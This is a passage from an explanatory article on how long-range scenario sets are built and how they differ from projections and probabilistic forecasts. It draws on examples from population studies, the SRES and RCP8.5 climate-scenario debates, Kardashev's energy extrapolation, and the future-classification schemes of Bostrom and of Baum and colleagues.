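# How long-range scenario sets are built and how they differ from forecasts

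## What scenarios, projections and forecasts are

A long-range scenario set is a small group of named, contrasting accounts of how civilization might develop over several decades to a thousand years or more. Each account, called a scenario, is an internally consistent description of one way the future could go, which its makers offer as possible rather than likely. They write the scenarios in a set together, to answer one question over one time horizon. Armies, oil companies, health ministries and climate scientists all use such sets. The practice belongs to futures studies. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) explains that the field uses the plural because its practitioners lay out several futures and do not try to predict one. The paper presents ten scenarios for Earth over the next thousand years, to give astronomers a wider range of examples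 when they look for signs of technology on other planets. It attaches no probability to any of them.

People often confuse scenarios with forecasts and projections, and the institutions that publish all three use the words loosely. Strictly, a forecast gives the probability of a defined outcome by a defined date, and anyone can later score it against what happened. A projection is what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. World population in 2100 is a good test case because demographers have published scenarios, projections and forecasts of it.

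### World population in 2100, stated three ways

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) forecasts an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak before the end of the century. Its central path rises from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

The UN's demographers estimate the probabilities in their population projections by simulating each country's population 2,000 times from 2024 to 2100. Each run uses one path each for fertility, life expectancy and net migration, drawn from statistical models of how these have varied in the past. The spread of the runs gives the probabilities, including the 80 and 95 per cent intervals that the UN publishes around its central figure. The runs treat the starting population's size, mortality and migration rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider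 than the published intervals.

Estimates of the chance that world population will peak before 2100 have changed considerably. A 2001 article in *Nature* put it at 80 to 90 per cent, according to *Dimensions of global population projections*. About a decade later, the United Nations put it at around 30 per cent. Its estimate has since risen to 80 per cent, largely because fertility in China and some other populous countries fell faster than its demographers had expected.

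The same UN team publishes thirteen projections in the strict sense, each of which yields a single outcome from fixed assumptions. In one, fertility stays at its 2024 level, and in another, international migration stops. In the low-fertility projection, women have fewer children on average than on the central path: 0.25 fewer for the first five years, 0.4 fewer for the next five, and 0.5 fewer from 2034 onwards. The high-fertility projection adds the same amounts to the central path. *UN population scenarios* (Nater, 2024) reports a 2100 population of just under 7 billion in the low case and 14.4 billion in the high case.

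Nater, who writes for the advocacy group Population Connection, calls both cases unrealistic. That is a fair criticism of them as guides to what will happen, but it does not make them false. "If women have half a child fewer than expected, the world will hold just under 7 billion people in 2100" is true whatever women do, provided the arithmetic is right. Demographers use such statements mainly for comparison. For example, subtracting a country's zero-migration result from its central one gives the effect of migration.

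The best-known scenarios are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how societies could develop that climate researchers use as common background. In SSP3, rival regional blocs turn inward, schooling stagnates in poor countries and birth rates there stay high. In SSP1, education spreads and families shrink. Population is one of many outcomes in each story and has to be consistent with the others. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives an example of how strict this requirement is. It describes new work by Samir KC, a demographer at the Austrian research institute, who extended four of the pathways to 2300. KC assumed that fertility and life expectancy would gradually converge across all countries, and left out SSP4 because its story of lasting inequality between and within countries contradicts that assumption.

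Under SSP2, the middle pathway, KC projects that world population would fall by 58 per cent between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. That implies roughly 10 billion people in 2100, almost exactly the UN's central figure. But the UN's demographers are estimating where population will probably go. KC shows where it would go if the world developed along the lines of SSP2, and does not estimate how likely that is.

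Labels don't reliably show whether a claim is a scenario, a projection or a forecast. The United Nations calls its thirteen what-if calculations "projection scenarios" and its simulations "probabilistic projections". Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) says the UN's figures are projections and not predictions, which is right for the thirteen scenarios but hard to reconcile with an 80 per cent probability. A textbook chapter, OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, includes scenarios among forecasting methods, though it adds that each scenario may have a low probability of occurring, whereas the chapter's other methods aim at a likely outcome. It is safer to check whether the author has given a probability, and for what. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a scenario holds, such as the chance that population passes 12 billion if the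 world follows SSP3.

### What could happen and what should happen

All the population scenarios above are exploratory. Their makers start from the present and ask what could happen. A normative scenario starts with a future that somebody wants, and its makers work back to the present to find out what would have to happen, and by when, to reach it. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named this procedure backcasting in 1982, in work on energy policy.

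The two approaches suit different kinds of uncertainty. A foresight guide from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, separates cognitive uncertainty, where people do not know how things will develop, from normative uncertainty, where they disagree about which future is desirable. More research can reduce cognitive uncertainty, but it will not settle whether a country should spend its money on making lives longer or on making them fairer. In several studies RIVM has written only one scenario, in which present trends continue and no government adopts a new policy. By the strict definitions this is a projection, and RIVM uses it for a normative purpose, to show people the coming problems so that they can debate what they would prefer.

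Much work falls between the two. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020) presents a forecast of population to 2100 together with alternatives to it. In one alternative, according to Nater, every country meets the UN's development targets for education and family planning by 2030, and the world has 6.3 billion people in 2100. The targets describe a desired future, but the population is projected forward from them. A true backcast would start with the world wanted in 2100 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it, such as how many schools to open next year.

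Writers on the future also sort it into possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures, often drawn as nested cones that widen with time. Possible futures are those nobody can rule out. Plausible futures are the narrower group that could come about given what people now understand of how the world works. Probable futures are narrower still, and forecasters work with these. Preferred futures can fall into any of these groups, since people may want something unlikely or dread something nearly certain. In the population example, a halving of world fertility next year is possible but hardly plausible, while a total of about 10 billion in 2100 is probable. Nater, whose organization wants a smaller population, prefers the low case of 7 billion but doubts that it will happen. Scenario builders mostly work with plausible futures. What counts as plausible is a matter of judgement, and two panels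 can disagree about it.

### Origins at RAND and Shell

Scenarios in this sense began with planning for nuclear war. In the 1950s, the physicist Herman Kahn worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the United States Air Force. Officers planning for a nuclear exchange had no past cases to base estimates on, so Kahn wrote out hypothetical sequences of events to make them think about how a war might start, where each side would face a decision and what might follow. The word "scenario" came from the film industry, where it meant the outline of a film.

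Kahn left in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, where he broadened the method from war to society at large. *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Anthony Wiener and published in 1967, looked thirty-three years ahead. Kahn and Wiener extended the main long-run trends of the time into what they called a surprise-free projection, built a "standard world" on it and then described variations in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. They wanted to give policymakers a framework for orderly discussion of the end of the century. The book also contained long lists of expected inventions, whose accuracy later researchers checked.

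Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, instead used scenarios to change how managers saw their business. Large companies in the 1960s tended to plan around one official future, which in the oil business meant steadily growing demand at a steady price. In the early 1970s, Wack came to think that the exporting countries would soon have both the power and the motive to hold back oil. A first round of scenarios did little more than set out the uncertainties, and managers could not use it. Wack's later rounds separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain, and addressed managers' own assumptions about the business. He considered a scenario a failure if it left those assumptions unchanged, however sound its contents.

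The price of oil roughly quadrupled after October 1973, and Shell's managers had already thought through something similar. Shell's reputation as a pioneer rests heavily on that episode, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that many organizations have since copied and extended its methods to cope with deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their causes or their probabilities. The episode is weak evidence that scenarios work, because it is a single case told largely by people who took part in it, and a company curious enough to employ Wack might have coped better than its rivals anyway.

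### What "long-range" means

Kahn and Wiener looked thirty-three years ahead, a long horizon for scenario work, and most scenarios still cover a shorter period. In this literature, "long-range" means a horizon anywhere from about 2100 to a thousand years ahead, and sometimes further.

According to RIVM, there is no clear-cut rule for choosing a scenario's time horizon. It has to be long enough for the uncertainties to matter, but not so long that the scenarios become speculative. RIVM suggests about 25 years for public health and 50 or more for climate, though even ten years can be a challenge for technology. It adds that policymakers seldom look more than a year or two ahead in practice. The usual methods suit policymakers because they start from already observable trends and early signs of change, which are useful for looking only a few decades ahead. Haqq-Misra and colleagues found no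 generalized method for horizons of centuries to a millennium.

Long-range scenarios usually end in 2100, largely by convention. The emissions scenarios in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, run to that date, as do most population projections. KC, in *Humanity after the peak*, objects that this is too short for slow processes such as sea-level rise or for infrastructure that lasts for generations. A chart that stops in 2100 can also mislead by seeming to show a plateau in world population. Under SSP2, population falls by just 2.4 per cent between its peak around 2080 and 2100, then declines steeply. The gap between pathways also widens after 2100. The highest of KC's four pathways is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100. By 2300, IIASA reports, it is 16 times the lowest, with about 1 billion people under SSP1 and SSP5 and more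 than 15 billion under SSP3.

Over such periods, the result depends on assumptions that past data cannot supply. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes a study of population to 2300 in which world fertility was not allowed to fall below 1.2 births per woman. At that rate, each generation would be about 40 per cent smaller than the last, and the population would shrink by 98 per cent after two centuries. The researchers thought it plausible that people would act well before then. People might, but the limit rests on a belief about collective behaviour in the twenty-third century, for which there are no data.

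Writers on the very long term have mostly extrapolated when they lacked a method. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated in 1964 that energy use growing by 1 per cent a year would match the output of the Sun in 3,200 years and that of a hundred billion such stars in 5,800. This is unobjectionable as a projection, but Kardashev also saw no reason why growth should slow substantially, and much of the search for extraterrestrial technology has adopted that view. Haqq-Misra and colleagues argue that such informal reasoning hides its assumptions and favours the familiar. They chose a thousand years for their own scenarios because it is well beyond the range of the climate scenarios and long enough for planetary-scale changes such as terraforming (making another world habitable). They concede that it is difficult to describe the world in detail so far ahead, but say the task is more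 manageable because they need only the features that a distant astronomer could detect.

### The steps most methods share

The methods differ less than their names suggest. Most of them go through six steps, though not always in the same order.

1. Question. The builders decide what the set is for. Haqq-Misra and colleagues asked what technological phenomena a future human society would produce and how to describe them. A health ministry might ask how many people will need long-term care.

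2. Horizon. They fix an end date and a geographical scale. RIVM leaves this until after the ranking of factors, because the right date depends partly on which factors turn out to matter.

3. Factors. They list whatever could drive the outcome, from published research, interviews and workshops. Checklists guard against gaps. RIVM's covers demographic, economic, socio-cultural, technological, environmental and political factors.

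4. Selection. They rank the factors by importance and by uncertainty. Those that score high on both are the critical uncertainties, and different outcomes for them set the scenarios apart. Factors also pull on one another: fast economic growth may bring more immigration and more warming, so the builders cannot combine outcomes freely. RIVM's guide describes the choice of a logic for the set as very often the hardest step, and it is where the methods diverge most. Some builders rely on a panel of experts, some work through a grid of every combination, and others run a simulation model or start from ready-made classes such as growth and collapse.

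5. Narrative. They turn each bare combination into an account of how the world gets there and what it is like, with figures where they can calculate them.

6. Use. A planner tries a decision against every scenario in the set and looks for one that holds up tolerably in all of them, or picks out early signs that would show which way events are going. RIVM advises reassuring policymakers that even findings about the distant future will end up as actions for the next few years. Scenarios for the year 3000 seldom lead to actions of that kind, and their users are more often researchers: Haqq-Misra and colleagues wrote theirs as templates for what a telescope might pick up.

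## How a scenario set differs from a probabilistic forecast

Scenario sets and probabilistic forecasts both describe several possible futures and can cover the same subject over the same period, but they differ in five ways.

| | Probabilistic forecast | Scenario set |
|---|---|---|
| What the makers claim | Each outcome has a stated probability | Each account is possible and internally consistent |
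| Do the outcomes exclude one another? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Do they cover everything? | Yes, so the probabilities add up to 100 per cent | No |
| How people measure success | They compare the probabilities with what happened | They ask whether users learned something or decided better |
| What a decision-maker does with it | Weighs the results of each option by their probability | Tries each option against every scenario |

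A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of each outcome, and most of its differences from a scenario set follow from this. When the UN's demographers give an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak before 2100, they also imply a 20 per cent chance that it will not. Exactly one of the two must happen, so the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Forecasters who distinguish more than two outcomes often include one such as "none of the above" so that the list is complete.

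The scenarios in a set do not have to be mutually exclusive. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expect. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race one another. The Office left likelihoods out of the report's scope, and it expects the real future to contain elements of all five scenarios or to pass from one into another. Percentages for the five would therefore be hard to interpret. For example, if progress slowed until 2028 and then took off, "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" would both have come partly true.

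A scenario set does not have to cover every possible future. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), published in 2000, left out global catastrophe, although other researchers had written scenarios in which the world fell into chaos within a decade or two. SRES excluded these because emissions might be low anyway in a stagnant or shrinking economy, and people would have more immediate problems. That was sensible in a study of emissions, but it means that the set does not span everything that could happen. *Learning from global emissions scenarios* (O'Neill and Nakicenovic, 2008) observes that users often take the SRES range for the full range of plausible emissions. They would be right only if the published studies behind SRES had covered that full range, which nobody had checked.

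Analysts can use the same model runs for a forecast or a scenario set. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a computer model run thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. A forecaster would use the runs to calculate how probable each temperature is in 2100, or how well a policy does on average. Someone working with scenarios might instead sort the runs by whether the policy does well or badly, then look for a cheap way to guard against the bad ones.

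Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a forecast does not show how their decisions affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still does not know whether any available action would change that chance. Scenarios are better at showing how a policy would fare in different conditions. But without probabilities for the scenarios, the official cannot work out how much to spend on preventing a failure that occurs in one scenario out of five.

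### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probabilistic forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

Someone who gives a 0.7 chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

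Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9, it worsens to 0.25, and if she says rain is certain, it worsens to 0.30. A single score means little, because events with a 0.7 chance fail to happen three times in ten. Separating skill from luck requires an average over many questions.

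A serious limitation of long-range probabilistic forecasts is that they can't be scored until the outcome is known. The UN's 80 per cent forecast will score 0.04 if population peaks before the end of the century and 0.64 if it does not, but the outcome may not be clear until 2100. Until then, people can judge the forecast only by how well the same forecasters or methods did on nearer questions, and hope that their skill carries over.

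Nobody can score a scenario in this way, even after the date has passed, because its makers gave no value for *p*. Assigning each scenario *p* = 1 and marking it down if it failed to come true would hold the makers to a claim they never made. A set would also score worse the more contrasting scenarios it contained, although its builders want contrast. It is also often unclear whether a scenario has come true. If the rival blocs of SSP3 appeared but birth rates in poor countries fell, one reader might count the scenario as a success and another as a failure.

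The projections inside a scenario are easier to check. If population and income turn out roughly as a modelling team assumed, but energy use is twice what its model produced, something is wrong with the model.

O'Neill and Nakicenovic mention three standards that other researchers had proposed for judging a scenario set as a whole: how well it predicted, how much it contributed to decisions and how much people learned from it. They applied the third to six exercises on greenhouse gas emissions. They concluded that the modelling teams had probably benefited a good deal, but that people had learned less from the exercises as a whole, because the teams produced many scenarios but did little to analyse them. This is a fairly candid verdict, since Nakicenovic had led the work on SRES, one of the six.

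### Why detail makes a story less likely

Most scenarios describe a chain of events. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first event multiplied by the probability of each later event given those before it. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one plausible, even though the whole scenario probably won't happen. For the whole scenario to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

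Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, and makes it less probable unless the detail is certain given the rest. "World population falls below 8 billion by 2100" must be at least as probable as "world population falls below 8 billion by 2100 because young people in cities stop having children". Psychologists have found in experiments that many people feel the more detailed version is more probable, because it supplies a reason. Scenario builders add detail to make a future easier to imagine and to test whether its parts fit together, which is reasonable as long as nobody thinks the detail makes the scenario more likely.

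A scenario becomes less likely to come true exactly as it gets more detailed. The chance that the world will match every figure, year by year, in any of the 40 SRES scenarios or in the UN's central population path is practically zero. To assign a useful probability, forecasters have to widen a scenario into a class of futures, such as all those in which emissions in 2100 are more than double today's.

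An outcome can be likely even though every scenario that leads to it is unlikely. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) found that scenarios with quite different populations, economies and technologies could lead to similar total emissions. If twenty mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 3 per cent chance and all lead to high emissions, together they give high emissions a 60 per cent chance. Showing that one of them is far-fetched hardly changes that probability.

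### The dispute over the SRES scenarios

Climate researchers argued publicly in 2001 about whether scenarios should be assigned probabilities. Six modelling teams had developed the 40 scenarios in the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) from four storylines. The storylines differed in whether the world became more integrated or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. All 40 scenarios assumed that governments would adopt no new climate policies. The IPCC called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

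SRES avoided anything that looked like a best guess because of how people had used the IPCC's previous set. That set, from 1992, had six scenarios and no official favourite, but according to O'Neill and Nakicenovic, most users picked the middle one, IS92a, called it "business as usual" and ignored the others. SRES therefore gave each family of scenarios its own storyline and presented no path as central.

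Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature*. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarizes his argument that policymakers need probabilities to judge the risks of climate change and decide how to respond. A city planning its flood defences, for example, should treat 5°C of warming very differently if the chance is one in three than if it is one in three hundred. Schneider accepted that the probabilities would be subjective but thought researchers were better placed than users to estimate them. The IPCC (2007) gives another reason for this view: decision-makers will inevitably supply their own probabilities, without the techniques that specialists have for controlling known biases.

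Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two members of the SRES team, replied in the same journal that July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. They considered social systems fundamentally different from natural ones. People can read a prediction about themselves and change course, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat whatever anyone predicts. The two also thought that experts who put numbers on something they are ignorant of only hide the uncertainty behind a spurious expert opinion. Schneider answered in 2002 that natural scientists also often have to estimate probabilities for systems they cannot measure.

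The argument that people may change course is weaker for SRES, because the most obvious response to a forecast of high emissions is to adopt climate policies, and the scenarios excluded new ones by assumption. That left uncertainty about how population, technology and incomes would develop without new policies, and demographers publish probabilities for population. But the same assumption means that any probabilities Schneider got for the SRES scenarios would have been conditional on no new climate policy, while the city planner needs to know the chance of 5°C when new policies are possible.

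Somebody soon filled the gap, as Schneider had predicted. *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, by Wigley and Raper, appeared on 20 July 2001, about two weeks after the reply in *Nature*. It put probabilities on the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C for warming between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper combined 35 SRES scenarios with 25 values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and five values each for the carbon cycle, air pollution particles and mixing in the oceans, which required 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They concluded that warming had a 90 per cent chance of falling between 1.7 and 4.9°C and only a 0.6 per cent chance of exceeding 5.8°C.

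Since the IPCC had not assigned likelihoods, Wigley and Raper treated all 35 scenarios as equally likely. Calling scenarios "equally valid" does not mean they are equally likely, and the choice made the result depend on how many scenarios of each kind the modelling teams had written. Ten more coal-heavy scenarios would have raised the estimated chance of extreme warming even if nothing in the world had changed. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that the assumption needed further investigation, and suspected that some of the high scenarios were too high because they ignored likely measures against ozone pollution. Both were climate scientists and still fell back on equal weights, so the episode hardly shows that experts will supply better numbers than anyone else.

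### How RCP8.5 became a forecast

People misunderstood the next generation of climate scenarios even more badly. In 2011 researchers published four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), named for the extra heating from human activity in 2100, in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, the highest, global carbon dioxide emissions triple by the end of the century and coal use grows fivefold.

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain that RCP8.5's makers chose it to represent the high end of published scenarios without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. About nine in ten of those scenarios therefore had lower emissions, some as low as those of RCP4.5. The percentile is not a probability, since modellers do not draw their scenarios at random from all possible futures. But many climate scientists and others described RCP8.5 as "business as usual",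 the most likely result if governments did nothing. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The pathway also looked like a continuation of recent history, since emissions had grown by 30 per cent in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars.

Criticism grew from about 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, who also co-wrote *On the death of RCP8.5*, used an article in *Nature* to ask other researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely. RCP8.5 also had defenders. According to TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, Schwalm and colleagues found that it matched total emissions from 2005 to 2020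 better than the other three pathways. This is weak support for RCP8.5 as a guide to 2100, because emissions pathways that start from the same point differ little over the first fifteen years, and the same analysis put 2050 emissions midway between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5.

People who treat RCP8.5 as a forecast also overestimate how much clean energy and climate policy have reduced expected warming. They would put the reduction at about 1.7°C, the gap between RCP8.5 and a current estimate of warming under today's policies. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare the current estimate with the average of the published scenarios without climate policy, which was about 3.5°C in 2100, and get a reduction of around 0.7°C. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

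The newest scenarios leave out the highest emissions of the earlier sets. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judge the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, to have become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. President Trump announced on social media that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But RCP8.5 described a future in which emissions triple without predicting it, so leaving out such high emissions was not an admission of a failed forecast. Many researchers had also mistaken the scenario for a forecast before Trump did.

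Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the new set gives between 1.6 and 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the old one. The scenarios have plain names, from "high" to "low-to-negative". None of them assumes a world without climate policy, so people can no longer mistake one for the result of doing nothing. Governments roll back existing policies in the high scenario and freeze them at their 2025 level in the medium one.

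Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no numerical probabilities. They say that other researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but only by making choices that the field as a whole does not share. They warn that the medium scenario is not the most likely one and that the real future may fall outside the range. Yet they make unquantified judgements of probability when they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring" and expect people to find the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between.

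They leave only the emissions without probabilities. Hausfather's forecast for 2100, conditional on the medium scenario, has a central estimate of 2.9°C and a 90 per cent chance of between 2.2 and 3.9°C.

Many readers may well take the new set's "medium" scenario for the expected future, as happened with IS92a, because of its name and its tie to current policy. Yet it is the second warmest of the seven. SRES tried to prevent this misreading by making no path look central. The new set has only a warning in the text, which may not be enough.

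### Does deep uncertainty rule probabilities out?

Scenario builders often defend the lack of probabilities by appealing to deep uncertainty. The Government Office for Science makes the strong claim that nobody can resolve uncertainty, unlike risk, by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Lempert and colleagues argue more carefully that when people disagree deeply about values as well as causes, experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and politicians will tend to believe whichever ones suit their existing views.

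Bayesians, who treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, reply that nobody can avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a town can build a sea wall for £10 million that would prevent £200 million of damage if the sea rose by a metre. The wall is worth building if the chance of such a rise is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of £200 million is £10 million. Councillors who care only about money and vote against the wall are acting as though the chance is below 5 per cent, even if they say they have no idea what it is. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency behaves as if they had assigned a probability to every outcome and were weighing the results accordingly.

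The reply is correct as far as it goes, but a choice gives only limited information about beliefs. The vote against the wall is consistent with a probability of 4 per cent or of one in a million. It also reflects values, since the councillors may think the rise quite likely but care little about the town's residents in 2100. And many people break Savage's rules. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, pointed out in 1961 that most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. If their choices reflected probabilities, they would have to think both red and black less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Some philosophers and economists regard this as a mistake and others as reasonable caution.

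The reply also applies only to a single person. The IPCC has 195 member governments, and Savage's proof does not show that they must share a probability.

In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lempert and colleagues do not object to probabilities, but they prefer to start with a policy and work out which probabilities would make it the wrong choice. In one study of how fast to cut emissions, the best near-term strategy depended mainly on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the climate would become highly variable. The researchers plotted these two probabilities on a chart and shaded the area in which their proposed strategy remained the best. Politicians who disagree about the exact probabilities can still agree on the strategy, as long as all their estimates fall inside the shaded area. This is the same calculation as the 5 per cent threshold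 for the sea wall. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, a 2024 history of these methods, adds that analysts who put probabilities on scenarios generally do so at the end, once decision-makers are ready to choose.

Deep uncertainty does not rule out probabilities, and scenario builders use rough ones whenever they decide what to include. Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts must choose which models and ranges of values to consider, and that a neglected possibility could undermine a policy that looks safe. When builders leave out a future as implausible, they are treating its probability as too small to matter.

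Deep uncertainty does rule out a single precise probability presented as everyone's view. The Bayesian argument cannot supply one, because it shows only that each person acts on some probability, not that experts' probabilities are reliable. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance of a metre's rise ran from 1 to 50 per cent, with an average of 20. A council given only the average would build the wall. If it were given the range, it would know that some experts put the chance below its 5 per cent threshold, and could ask them why.

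## Starting from broad classes: expansion, plateau, decline and extinction

Some scenario builders work from the top down. They choose something to track, such as technology, population or energy use, and list the broad shapes its path could take. It could rise, level off, swing up and down, or fall to nothing. Each shape defines a class of futures, and the builders write one or more scenarios for each class to explain why the path takes that shape and what life is like along it. The method suits long horizons because it doesn't require knowing which trends will matter. Nobody can list those for the year 3000, but by then civilization will have grown, shrunk, stayed much the same or disappeared.

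### Extrapolating a single path

The simplest alternative is to assume one shape and extend it. Kardashev did this in 1964, when he ranked civilizations by the energy they use. A Type I civilization uses about as much as humanity did then, which he put at 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun, and a Type III civilization uses the output of its galaxy.

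Going from Type I to Type II means multiplying energy use by 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. Growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies it by 1.01 every year, so the number of years, *t*, has to satisfy 1.01ᵗ = 10¹⁴. Taking logarithms gives:

*t* = ln(10¹⁴) / ln(1.01) = 32.24 / 0.00995 ≈ 3,240 years

Kardashev rounded this to 3,200. In other words, energy use doubles about every 70 years and takes between 46 and 47 doublings to reach 10¹⁴.

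At 0.1 per cent a year, the same rise takes about 32,000 years. The starting figure matters much less, since a tenfold overestimate of energy use in 1964 would delay Type II by only about 230 years. Kardashev's date therefore depends almost entirely on the growth rate staying the same for 3,200 years, although industrial economies have existed for less than 300.

Kardashev's estimate of 5,800 years for the step to Type III is also too short. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even a civilization that spread at the speed of light could not reach most of the Galaxy's stars in that time.

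In a 1973 passage that Haqq-Misra and colleagues quote, Carl Sagan advised astronomers to search the nearer galaxies for Type II and Type III civilizations rather than for younger ones. Other astronomers replied that long-lived civilizations might grow more slowly or never expand into space. The space-exploration site Centauri Dreams describes later research which found that even huge populations would not need to cover their planet with solar panels to get enough power, let alone surround their star. Scenario builders who start from broad classes have to consider such possibilities, which extrapolating a single path leaves out.

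### Dividing futures by how far civilization develops

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts futures by their level of technological development. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, draws a graph with time along the bottom and technology up the side. A band across the middle represents the human condition, and his four families of scenarios are the ways in which a path can stay in the band or leave it:

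- Extinction: humanity comes to an end.
- Recurrent collapse: civilization falls and recovers again and again without leaving the band.
- Plateau: development levels off inside the band, either near today's level or some way above it.
- Posthumanity: development rises out of the top of the band.

A society counts as posthuman if it has more than a trillion people or a life expectancy above 500 years. It also counts if a large part of its population is far more intelligent than anyone alive today, if most people have almost complete control over what they see, hear and feel, or if psychological suffering has become rare. Any other change of similar size qualifies too. A society of a trillion people with ordinary bodies and brains would therefore be posthuman.

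Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, also propose four classes. The paper has fourteen authors and grew out of a workshop discussion in Sweden in 2017. They ask what civilization will look like in a million, a billion or a trillion years:

- Status quo: civilization continues in a form that people today would broadly recognize.
- Catastrophe: one or more events do it serious harm, and it may or may not recover.
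- Technological transformation: a breakthrough in artificial intelligence, biotechnology or manufacturing with atomic precision puts it on a fundamentally different course.
- Astronomical: it spreads beyond Earth into the wider cosmos.

The two lists divide futures differently. Bostrom classifies a path by where it ends up, so a civilization that collapses, recovers and later becomes posthuman belongs only to posthumanity. Baum and colleagues treat a catastrophe as an event along the way, so for them the same path belongs to both catastrophe and technological transformation. Their technological and astronomical classes also overlap, because both involve expansion and because better technology makes space travel easier. They acknowledge the overlaps but keep the classes separate, partly because different researchers study them. For example, demographers and economists extrapolate the status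 quo, while astrobiologists study expansion into space. This is a reasonable way to organize a field, but the overlaps mean that the probabilities of the four classes would not add up to 100 per cent.

The status quo is also hard to define, because it could mean that civilization stays as it is or that it keeps changing as it does now. A trend that continues for centuries can produce a very different world. Baum and colleagues would count as status quo UN population paths that reach about 9.5 to 13.5 billion people in 2100.

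Baum and colleagues say only that futures outside their four classes appear unlikely. Bostrom's list has a clearer gap, because no family covers a single collapse after which the survivors never rebuild. He considers this case but finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would spare the species yet make recovery permanently impossible.

Baum and colleagues are less confident about recovery. They think survivors would probably keep or regain farming, though perhaps after a very long wait. People with roughly modern minds have lived through three warm periods between ice ages in the last 300,000 years and took up farming in only one. Industry could be harder to recover. It arose independently just once, in Britain, possibly through a rare combination of expensive labour, cheap energy and scientific culture, and people have since used up the most accessible fuels and ores. But rivers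 could still supply power, and ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal. Baum and colleagues tentatively conclude that survivors who lost industry would have about an even chance of regaining it.

One industrial revolution is very weak evidence of how often industrial revolutions happen, as they point out. It is equally weak evidence for Bostrom's view that recovery is nearly always possible, so a scenario set covering several millennia should probably include a permanent return to farming.

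### Which classes could last?

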